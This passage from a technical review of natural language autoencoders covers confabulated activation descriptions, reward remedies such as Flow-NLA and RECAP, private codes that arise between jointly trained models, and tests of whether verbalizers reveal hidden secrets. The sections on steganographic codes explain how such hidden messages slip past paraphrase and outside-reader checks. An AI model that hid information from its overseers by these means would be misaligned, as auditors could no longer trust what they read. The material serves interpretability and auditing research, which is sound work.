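| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Only 7.4% of the claims about Qwen's texts had support. Zhang and Turner found 7.6% for their own NLA for the same model, using a different judge and different texts, so the high error rate is unlikely to be due to one judge.

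A description can be useful despite so many errors because most of the questions don't depend on the details it gets wrong. One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of a performer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then offered the surname "Gellell" and the name "Tracy Ellzell". These names are all wrong, but the description still conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name. Two of the invented surnames end in "ell", as "Grizzell" does, so they may preserve part of its spelling.

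Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three models and followed them over time. As FVE rose, so did what they call the confabulation index, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index combines two measures:

index = ½ × (unsupported share / its starting value + writing defects / their starting value)

Half of the index measures bad writing, despite its name. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, from around 70%, while writing defects roughly doubled or more, so most of the rise in the index came from the writing. Also, any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will be correlated. The results show that better reconstruction can accompany more false claims, but not how strongly one causes the other.

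Over the same runs, the descriptions became better at distinguishing similar texts. They raised the judge's typical probability for the correct answer from 50% to 60–67% after the warm start, and to 68–82% later in training.

### One changed claim and many changed names

If the reconstructor relied on each specific claim, changing one should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto tested this with 1,517 claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. On Dingeto's rescaled measure, the unedited descriptions scored 0.84 out of 1.

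Only 2.1% of the edits lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, while 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6% by more than 0.10. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the score isn't very sensitive. In a control, the score detected topics known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If the test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure for the 0.05 threshold would still be only about 8%.

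One language model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits and often rewrote the surrounding text too. These extra changes made the reconstruction appear about seven times as dependent on the claims as it was. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

An independent experimenter got an apparently opposite result by changing all the specific details at once. Their NLA for Qwen3.6-27B had an FVE of 0.413, and about 90% of its names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, or more than half. Rewriting the general statements about subject and style, while keeping the details, lowered it by only 0.072. The same edits to descriptions from Anthropic's released NLAs lowered the FVE by 0.394 and 0.103.

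Replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" with "Austin" in one description lowered the FVE by 0.89. Changing the subject from geography to finance while keeping the original names lowered it by only 0.003. The reconstructor apparently inferred the subject from the names.

The two results are compatible for several reasons, one of which is the number of details changed. If a description contains ten details and changing them all lowers the score by 0.2, each change accounts for 0.02 on average, which is about the lowest of Dingeto's thresholds. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies use different scores.

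Several details can also suggest the same subject, as "Bing Maps", "Redmond" and "Microsoft" do, so the reconstructor can still identify it when one of them changes. Replacing all three removes the common subject and may suggest a different one. The swaps also included quotations, which often contain the last few words of the text. Since the reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph, changing the quotations there could cause much of the increase in reconstruction error.

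Dingeto's tests of larger changes point the same way:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the words that carry content | 0.04 |

The reconstructor relies heavily on content words as a group but rarely on any one claim. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the general meaning of the text. Based on the swaps, specific names may convey much of this meaning even when they are false.

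A more decisive test would replace the names one by one and track the score, leaving the last paragraph untouched. It would also compare replacements from the same field, such as "Google Maps" for "Bing Maps", with replacements from a different field. If names mainly convey the subject, same-field replacements should change the score little.

### Why the verbalizer names things it doesn't know

The correct detail may be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained probes to read the subject of a text and its specific facts from single activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered the subject about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. For 316 false claims, Dingeto also checked whether the correct word was among the top 50 next-token predictions at each layer. It was there in 0.6% of cases at the layer that the NLA reads and in 10.1% near the end of the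 network. With this method, a few of the missing details can be read from later layers, but most can't.

Suppose a verbalizer can detect only that an activation represents "a technology company near Seattle". Writing "Microsoft" takes fewer tokens and suggests many of the same things, so it may help the reconstructor more than the accurate but less specific description would. Even when the company is not Microsoft, the reconstructor can still produce an activation close to the original.

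False statements that still rebuild the activation are a problem for anyone who needs the exact fact. Denamganaï took 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B, and had a language model write a short true account of each. The model then altered one or two claims to produce fluent false versions. Another language model ranked the accounts using an NLA description, and was scored on a scale from 0% for shuffled descriptions to 100% for a perfect ranking.

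This judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the description, and between 92% and 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account referred to, where several methods using either the descriptions or the activations scored 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions conveyed the subject but seldom the detail that separated a true account from a false one.

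Lek and colleagues got more encouraging results with pairs of similar texts. Their judge answered a question about a specific difference between two real texts, which may also have differed in other ways. Denamganaï's false accounts could differ from the true one in a detail that was not in the description.

### Rewarding more of the information

One remedy is to measure reconstruction quality differently. The word "horizontal" did not reduce the squared error in Lek and colleagues' earlier example of an activation that may point left, right, up or down.

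Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description:

blurred copy = a × activation + b × random noise, where a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the blurred copy lies at (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling. The table shows the calculation of the best possible estimate, the average of the four directions weighted by their probabilities.

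| Description | Probability of right | Probability of up | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

The word now earns a large reward because it resolves the ambiguity left in the blurred copy. Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels, because an almost clean copy reveals the activation without any description and pure noise brings back the original problem. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" would earn about 1 bit, which is the information it carries.

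The next table compares the usual training with Flow-NLA on the same target models.

| Target model | Questions about the text, usual | Questions about the text, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

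Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims and writing defects, though most of their claims were still unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly prevented the usual increase.

It isn't clear why the method makes descriptions more truthful. The argument about directions concerns how much information a description carries, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement still earns a reward if it helps remove the noise. Perhaps rewarding a verbalizer for partial information reduces its incentive to invent specific details. The researchers also warn that other differences between the two setups make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

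### Rewarding true claims directly

The experimenter who swapped names tried a simpler remedy. A program finds the names and numbers in a description and calculates what share of them appear in the original text. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" appears in the text, it scores 0.5. Adding this score to the reward for 800 steps raised the share from 12% to 42%, while FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. True names therefore worked as well as false ones for reconstructing the activation at that level.

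This reward checks only whether a name appears in the text. "Bob lent Alice a book" would receive the full reward for a text in which Alice lent the book to Bob. A verbalizer could also raise its score by leaving out names it had low confidence in. Even after training, more than half of the names and numbers in its explanations were absent from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims instead. Descriptions often predict what comes next, so the judge saw four possible continuations written by the target model as well as the text before the activation. The judge scored each description from 1 to 9, and this score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. After 50 steps at the end of ordinary training, claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The NLA became worse at noticing concepts the researchers had added to the activations, but its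 other test scores did not meaningfully decline.

Applying this kind of supervision throughout training also reduced false claims, but made the descriptions vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with prolonged supervision referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but would also fit many other texts.

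The judge for the brief version had instructions to give almost no credit for vague statements, and that version's descriptions became only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale. Even with such an instruction, a verbalizer can do better by staying vague. If a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a vague statement earns nothing, a verbalizer whose guesses are right 20% of the time loses 0.6 points per guess on average. Supervision can't supply details that the activation lacks, though it can make a verbalizer report what it already detects.

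Selecting among finished descriptions is even less effective. Dingeto generated five for each activation and had a language model choose the most truthful. The rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because good descriptions were rare among the candidates. Training the verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depends on didn't work either. The verbalizer raised its reward by rearranging its sentences, but the share of claims that affected the reconstruction when changed individually stayed about the same.

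### Support in the text and truth about the model

All these measures of truth compare a description with the text that the target model read, so they don't establish whether the description is right about the model itself. Lek and colleagues' judge skips claims about hidden computation, and Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their analysis of confabulation to claims about the input text. Readers can't infer the error rate for claims about the model's thinking from these results, but frequent errors in the checkable claims are a reason for caution about the rest.

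A description can be true of the activation but false of the text. If a model wrongly represents Bob as the lender in "Alice lent Bob a book", a faithful description of its activation would name Bob as the lender, and a judge with the text would mark the description false. The descriptions mentioned earlier, which presented a user writing in English as really Russian, may be a real example.

Comparing descriptions with features from sparse autoencoders is a more direct check on the model, because the features come from its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between the two. But descriptions are more specific than features, which tend to represent broad concepts. A feature for Korean history can support a description's theme without confirming that the model is representing a particular king.

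Lek and colleagues warn that rewards based on the text would also bias descriptions away from information that only the activation can provide. An auditor who already has the text would learn most from that information. In the Russian case, a reward for names found in the prompt would have discouraged the word that gave the researchers their lead.

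## Codes private to the writer and the reader

Some false statements help any reader, as "Microsoft" does when the text concerns another technology company. A private code helps only the reader that trained with the writer. It is wording that meets three conditions:

- The reader depends on it, so changing it makes the recovery worse.
- An outside reader, which had no part in the writer's training, can't use it.
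- Its ordinary meaning is false, or is irrelevant to the information it carries.

The name "Microsoft" fails the second condition, and a false remark that every reader ignores fails the first. A pair of models that uses "Rome" for Paris meets all three. The long quotations that Bazzani and Mossing found in some descriptions are a borderline case. A person learns little about the model's state from them, but another model could use them too, so they aren't private.

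A code can develop without either model intending to hide anything, because training tends to preserve any convention that raises the score, whether or not an outsider can understand it.

### Hidden detail in a map

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found it in networks trained with Zhu and colleagues' cycle consistency loss. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the second network put the dots back in the right places.

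A street map leaves out roof markings and most trees, so many photographs fit the same map. But training penalised the networks whenever they failed to reconstruct the original photograph, so the first network learned to store the missing detail in a faint pattern on the map. The pattern became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in areas that looked blank. A third network was trained alongside them to distinguish generated maps from real ones, but this didn't prevent such a faint pattern.

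Chu and colleagues then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the returned photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map did little harm. The second network therefore got most of its information from the fine pattern, not from the shapes a person would recognise as the map.

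The second network had also adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues could make it produce whatever photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern they needed became weaker as training went on.

### Words that lose their meaning

Joint training can change how a pair of models uses words, even though text has no pixels to alter slightly. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) took two models that could already translate, one from French to English and one from English to German, and trained them together on picture captions, rewarding only the German output. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the intermediate English and the final German.

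| Joint training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, rewards for German and fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, rewards for German, fluent English and a match with the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Rewarding only the German improved the German but ruined the English. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a correct translation would have said "child". In Lee and colleagues' examples, the second model still produced the German word for child. No training text linked "punk" with children, so the two models must have developed this usage during joint training. This code doesn't explain all of the loss in English quality, because the English also became repetitive, as in "table table table".

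A reward for fluent English restored much of the English score, but a fluent sentence can still leave out part of the meaning or change it. One caption omitted the colour of a man's black jacket. Adding a reward for matching the picture helped further, and Lee and colleagues saw no substitutions like "punk" in that version. The German also improved with each added reward, so the pair hadn't needed the code to do the task well.

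A code can even use true sentences. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied a game in which a speaker sees two pictures and sends a message about one, and a listener has to pick that picture. A speaker and listener that developed their own language from scratch succeeded 98% of the time on difficult pairs, but people who read the same messages did no better than guessing.

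In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture, so every message was fluent and true. As Lazaridou and colleagues let training change more of the two networks, the listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the caption had acquired an extra meaning for the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture was darker. Checking whether the caption was true would not have revealed that extra meaning.

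They also tried a listener that was trained on human captions and then kept fixed while the speakers trained. This improved people's accuracy with three of the four speakers. But the fixed listener was still more accurate than people were with all four, which suggests that the speakers had learned some of its quirks.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied models that write English instructions for other models to carry out. They proved that training on many tasks eliminates drift from words' original meanings in one family of signalling games, and found that it reduces drift in a complex strategy game. A changed meaning that helps with one task may hinder another. NLAs are normally trained on only one task, reconstruction.

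### Rewording NLA descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their NLAs by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered it much more. Both of these changes also remove information, so the FVE would fall even without a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of hidden messages.

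These tests are good at detecting a code that depends on exact wording. If the verbalizer conveyed something by using "large" instead of "big", or by its punctuation, a French translation would usually destroy the signal. But the tests can miss a code that depends on false content. A French translation would still refer to Rome, and a reconstructor that has learned to treat Rome as Paris may do so in either language. An average over many descriptions could also hide a code that appears in only a few.

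A large drop wouldn't have proved there was a code either, because a reconstructor learns from descriptions in one style. When Dingeto gave the released reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B the original text instead of the description, the rescaled score fell from 0.84 to 0.27, although the text contained everything the target model had read. Dingeto attributes part of this gap to the reconstructor being specialised for descriptions.

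In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, reconstruction of the activations improved even as the text became garbled, so the reconstructor was getting information from text that people couldn't read. The drift penalty is probably a better safeguard than a reward for fluency alone, because it compares the text with what the verbalizer would have written about the same activation after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough optimisation would probably produce hidden messages, though they haven't seen this since adding the warm start.

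### Stories with known facts

It is hard to tell a code from an ordinary mistake when nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small target models on invented stories with a fixed template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all drawn at random from short lists. The NLA reads an activation taken after the first three appear but before the last two, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending. The verbalizer first learned from true descriptions of whole stories, then trained with a reconstructor to improve reconstruction.

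In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and later painted and found a shell. The description scored 0.94 out of 1 despite these four false claims. Dingeto then replaced one word at a time with another from the same list. If the score fell by more than 0.05, Dingeto counted the reader as depending on that claim. The table shows the results, with the drop in score in brackets.

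| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader depends on it** | None | "market" (0.10), "mirror" (0.11), "paint" (0.14) |
| **Reader doesn't depend on it** | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

False claims that the reader depends on may be part of a code. "Paint" is the clearest candidate. The activation can't contain the activity, so the word can't be a mistaken report of it. But changing the word lowered the score more than any other change, so it must convey something else.

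Dingeto found codes in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with similar stories about a marketplace. For the coded items, such as the place or the object, the share of claims the reader depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

The table alone doesn't show whether a false statement such as "Microsoft" is a code or is generally helpful. Dingeto therefore replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims about coded items with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims remained important to the reconstruction, so the drop probably wasn't just because the independent reconstructor was worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and order, gave similar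 results, within about five percentage points.

Replacing the reader is a stronger test than paraphrasing because it can expose codes in the content as well as in the wording. But it works only if the new reader learned to interpret explanations independently of the original. The test would miss any odd usage that both had learned from the same warm-start data.

The design of the stories may also make codes more common than they are in ordinary NLAs. The warm start taught the verbalizer to state an activity and an ending every time, although the activation contained neither. The verbalizer therefore had nothing to report in those two parts of each description, and could learn to use them for codes instead. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "market" and "mirror" appeared where the verbalizer could have given a true report.

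### Outside readers for released NLAs

Denamganaï replaced the readers of two released NLAs with readers from another family of NLAs. Each reader converted a description, a true account of a conversation and altered accounts of it into activations. It then ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the description's.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reader did no worse than the original one. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reader did better when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the writer and reader shared some private conventions. But neither original reader was good at telling the true account from the false ones, and neither did significantly better than chance once Denamganaï paraphrased the true account. Codes therefore don't explain why the descriptions fail to convey such details.

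The utility judge that Lek and colleagues used is also an outside reader. It successfully answered questions about the text, which implies that much of the information in the descriptions is in their ordinary meaning, though some descriptions could also contain a code.

### Training the target model to keep facts readable

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the verbalizer or reconstructor. An earlier attempt had trained the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions, but this erased facts that probes had previously been able to read. RECAP adds simple predictors that try to read chosen facts from an activation, and trains them together with the target model:

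training loss = next-token loss + w × predictors' loss

The weight w sets how much the predictors matter. The correct answers come from the text, so this training doesn't rely on a verbalizer's account. Dingeto checks the result with freshly trained probes, because the target model might have adapted to the original predictors.

In the story models, fresh probes decoded the chosen facts perfectly. New verbalizers for these models stated the facts correctly almost every time, and the reconstruction depended on the stated facts. No codes appeared in any of the five runs. In the story about Mia, the new verbalizer correctly named the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about 0.3. It still got the ending wrong, but that claim did not affect the reconstruction.

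Dingeto argues that codes can't form under RECAP because the predictors read the activation directly, with no text in between. That rules out a code between the target model and the predictors, but the verbalizer still passes text to the reconstructor, and the two could in principle use one name to stand for another. A more likely reason codes don't form is that the true words from the warm start already work so well that a code would improve little.

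RECAP slightly increases the target model's next-token loss, which Dingeto measures in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. The increase was only 0.001 nats in the story models. Dingeto also applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, the loss increased by 0.010 nats, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 512 chosen words, it increased by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability.

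The benefits transferred only partly to Pythia. With 64 chosen words, 44% of a fresh verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared were true, compared with 6% for a verbalizer on a model trained without RECAP. The reader still depended on more of the statements than were true, which was the pattern that had revealed codes in the stories. The gap was 33 percentage points, compared with 42 without RECAP.

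Probes were more reliable than the verbalizer's text. When Dingeto set a probe to find the same share of the words that had appeared as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the probe's positive answers were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbalizer's statements. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the verbalizer's claims with a probe. A probe scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% of the time without it. The reconstruction score can't replace this check, because someone could optimise a false description to score well.

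RECAP protects only the content that researchers choose in advance. For words outside that content, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the model trained without it. Developers would therefore have to know early on which facts an auditor will need, which ordinary NLAs don't require. The protection also faded when Dingeto continued training Pythia without the predictors. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, though using the predictors on every tenth step preserved much of it.

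## Whether the description comes from the activation or from guesswork

A description can be true and free of private codes but still give an auditor no new information about the target model. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so if an activation gives it a rough idea of what the target was reading, it can write sensible things about that text, as anyone with the text could.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether descriptions of activations convey privileged information, meaning information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

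Suppose the target model is given "17 + 25 =" and the description of its activation predicts the answer 42. The target may have already calculated 42, and the verbalizer read it from the activation. Or the activation may have contained only the problem "17 + 25", and the verbalizer did the addition itself. The description would be the same in both cases. If the activation does represent 42, mentioning it helps the reconstructor no matter how the verbalizer got it, so the reconstruction score can't show whether the verbalizer read the answer or calculated it.

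Sums that the target gets wrong are more revealing. If the correct answer is 42 but the target answers 43, a description that predicts 42 suggests that the verbalizer probably did its own arithmetic. If it predicts 43, the verbalizer probably read the answer from the activation, although a verbalizer that began as a copy of the target might make the same mistake itself.

### Tests that a reader of the text can pass

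Li and colleagues examined two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the model to answer questions about activations. Earlier work had tested both on general knowledge. For example, the target model processes text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the dollar as the country's currency.

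For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The last column controls for what a model with the same knowledge can infer from the input. The text alone was enough to answer these questions, so a good score on them is not evidence of privileged information. The verbalizers may still have read the answers from the activations.

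They could also have recovered the text first. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With one layer's activations for every token, the answers also averaged 64%. With a single token's activation, the usual input to an NLA, the reconstructions were worse, but answers based on them still matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

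### Giving the writer and the target different knowledge

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer's descriptions draw on information in the target or on its own training. They trained the target on facts that were not in the verbalizer's training data. For these facts, they invented people and gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a reader could guess them from stereotypes. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they used made-up names and attributes. The table again shows average accuracy.

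| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names, but only 3% after the shuffle. When the verbalizers were given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy after the shuffle, probably because it produces many outputs for each question and only one has to be right.

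Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by training the verbalizer, and not the target, on the made-up facts. A verbalizer that reported only information in the target should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But accuracy was no lower than when both models had been trained on the facts, when LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%.

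The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. They may mean that the verbalizers couldn't read unfamiliar facts, or that the activations didn't contain them in a readable form. On a larger set of made-up people, a simple probe averaged only 25%, which leaves the second possibility open. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't include NLAs.

### Made-up descriptions of maths problems

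The same question arises about NLA descriptions when a model solves a problem without writing down its working. Researchers gave about 900 competition maths problems to Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and made the models answer immediately. The researchers then used the released NLAs to describe the activation just before each answer.

Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. Before its correct answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at reasoning that could have led to the answer, compared with 14% before its wrong answers. We would expect this gap if the verbalizer recovered the problem and made up the rest, because it is easier to invent a route to a correct answer than to a particular wrong one. We would also expect it if Gemma had reasoned properly only on the problems it got right.

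In one of the more impressive cases, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The verbalizer's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, of which 561 is the smallest. This seemed to explain the mistake, but Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same cause without the description. Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts to make up a description from the problem and the wrong answer.

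The researchers also tested how well made-up descriptions could reconstruct an activation. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten examples of real descriptions and had it invent new ones from the problem statements alone. A single made-up description usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real one, but the best of ten could match it, so a score that high is possible without access to the target's reasoning.

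This comparison controls for what the problem statement provides, but it favours the inventions in two ways. Sonnet had the whole problem, while the verbalizer had only one activation. Choosing the best of ten also requires the real activation, so the choice can add as much as log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about it. The result shows only that the verbalizer's reconstruction score can't rule out guessing.

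Another comparison removed what the problems had in common. The researchers took a question about how many cans of soup one dollar would buy and varied the price of a can. They then compared the NLA's reconstructions of each target with a constant guess, the average activation over all the variants. The constant guess was closer to the target for all three models. Across the full range of problems, it was still closer than the reconstructions from Qwen's NLA.

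An NLA can do well on varied text and still fail this test because the variants' activations are so similar. Suppose their average squared distance from their mean is 0.02, and the NLA's error is 0.15. FVE measured against that mean is then 1 − 0.15/0.02, or −6.5. The descriptions may still contain some information about the price. If the reconstructor makes much the same error every time, its output can still move in the right direction when the price changes. Gemma's reconstructions followed the changes to some extent, but Qwen's showed no sign of this.

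### Activation oracles and text inversion

Similar doubts apply to activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions or the properties of a text. In others, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to produce up to 20 tokens from just before or after it.

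That last task trains an oracle to recover nearby text, which is known as text inversion. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have taken the topic from the text and guessed the uncertainty.

One experiment tested this by keeping the words the same. Qwen3 32B received maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The experiment used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's working on both versions. An oracle received the activations for each phrase and was asked whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. Text inversion couldn't have helped, because the words were identical. But the activations at those tokens may not have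 encoded the gap, in which case the oracle had nothing to find.

In tests of NLAs on maths problems, an oracle solved problems for itself, as in the example of 17 + 25. When it had activations from the problem text, the oracle for Qwen3 8B wrote convincing solutions just as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong as when it was right. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, when asked to put 128 students into teams of at most eight, Qwen correctly answered 16, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get 4.

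Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA is less exposed to this kind of guessing because it is not asked a question. If they had asked an oracle whether the model took its user for a Russian speaker, the question would have suggested the answer. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. They also expect a verbalizer to draw fewer conclusions of its own than a reader of the whole conversation would, because it receives only one activation, though they don't rule these out.

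### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

Verbalizers can also report things that nobody could have recovered from the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used versions of four open models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They described these models' activations with the released verbalizers, which had trained only on the original models.

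All the versions of a model read the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. Descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in this shared text, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. For one prompt that asked for the secret word, descriptions of the same token mentioned the moon in one version of Gemma 3 12B, a ship in another and snow in the third.

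This comparison keeps the text and the verbalizer the same and changes only the target, so the difference must come from the activations. Neither text inversion nor information about the secret in the verbalizer's weights can explain it. Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with an oracle trained without activations from fine-tuned models. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method of reading internal states.

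Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the most useful positions for recovering such secrets came before the user's prompt, where the text is the same in every conversation. They also gave verbalizers combinations of activations that no text had produced. For example, they might add the activations for "Greece" and "Oslo" and subtract the one for "Athens" to try to get "Norway". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. Because "Oslo" alone might suggest Norway, the researchers also tested the cases where the activation for the word in the position of "Oslo" never led to the expected answer by itself. In those cases, the combination still led to it 77% to 82% of the time.

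Verbalizers can find a secret word such as "moon" but scored zero on facts about Li and colleagues' made-up people, possibly because "moon" is a familiar concept that a model trained to hint at it may represent throughout a conversation. A fact about a made-up person may be absent from an activation until the model needs it, and the verbalizer would have to express it in words it had never learned. Results also depend on the method. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had taught the target, although the input text didn't contain them.

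Bazzani and Mossing found a different kind of support. Qwen3-8B judged facts such as a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the text, although the descriptions covered only four to eight positions in each document. The researchers chose attributes that help a model predict the next word but that its training as an assistant probably never taught it to report.

Such facts would be privileged information relative to Qwen, but not to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which could judge them from the text. The verbalizer also had an advantage over the ordinary Qwen that read the text, because its warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to draw conclusions about authors. To separate the two explanations, one could train another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text and compare its answers with those based on NLA descriptions.

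The value of a description therefore depends partly on what other information the auditor has. In the study of odd behaviour by Karvonen and colleagues, where the predictor already had the conversation, oracles and sparse autoencoders helped as little as NLA descriptions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected. But where an edit changed the behaviour, they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection, which it could also do from the conversation alone.

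### A hidden objective and a verbalizer that already knew about it

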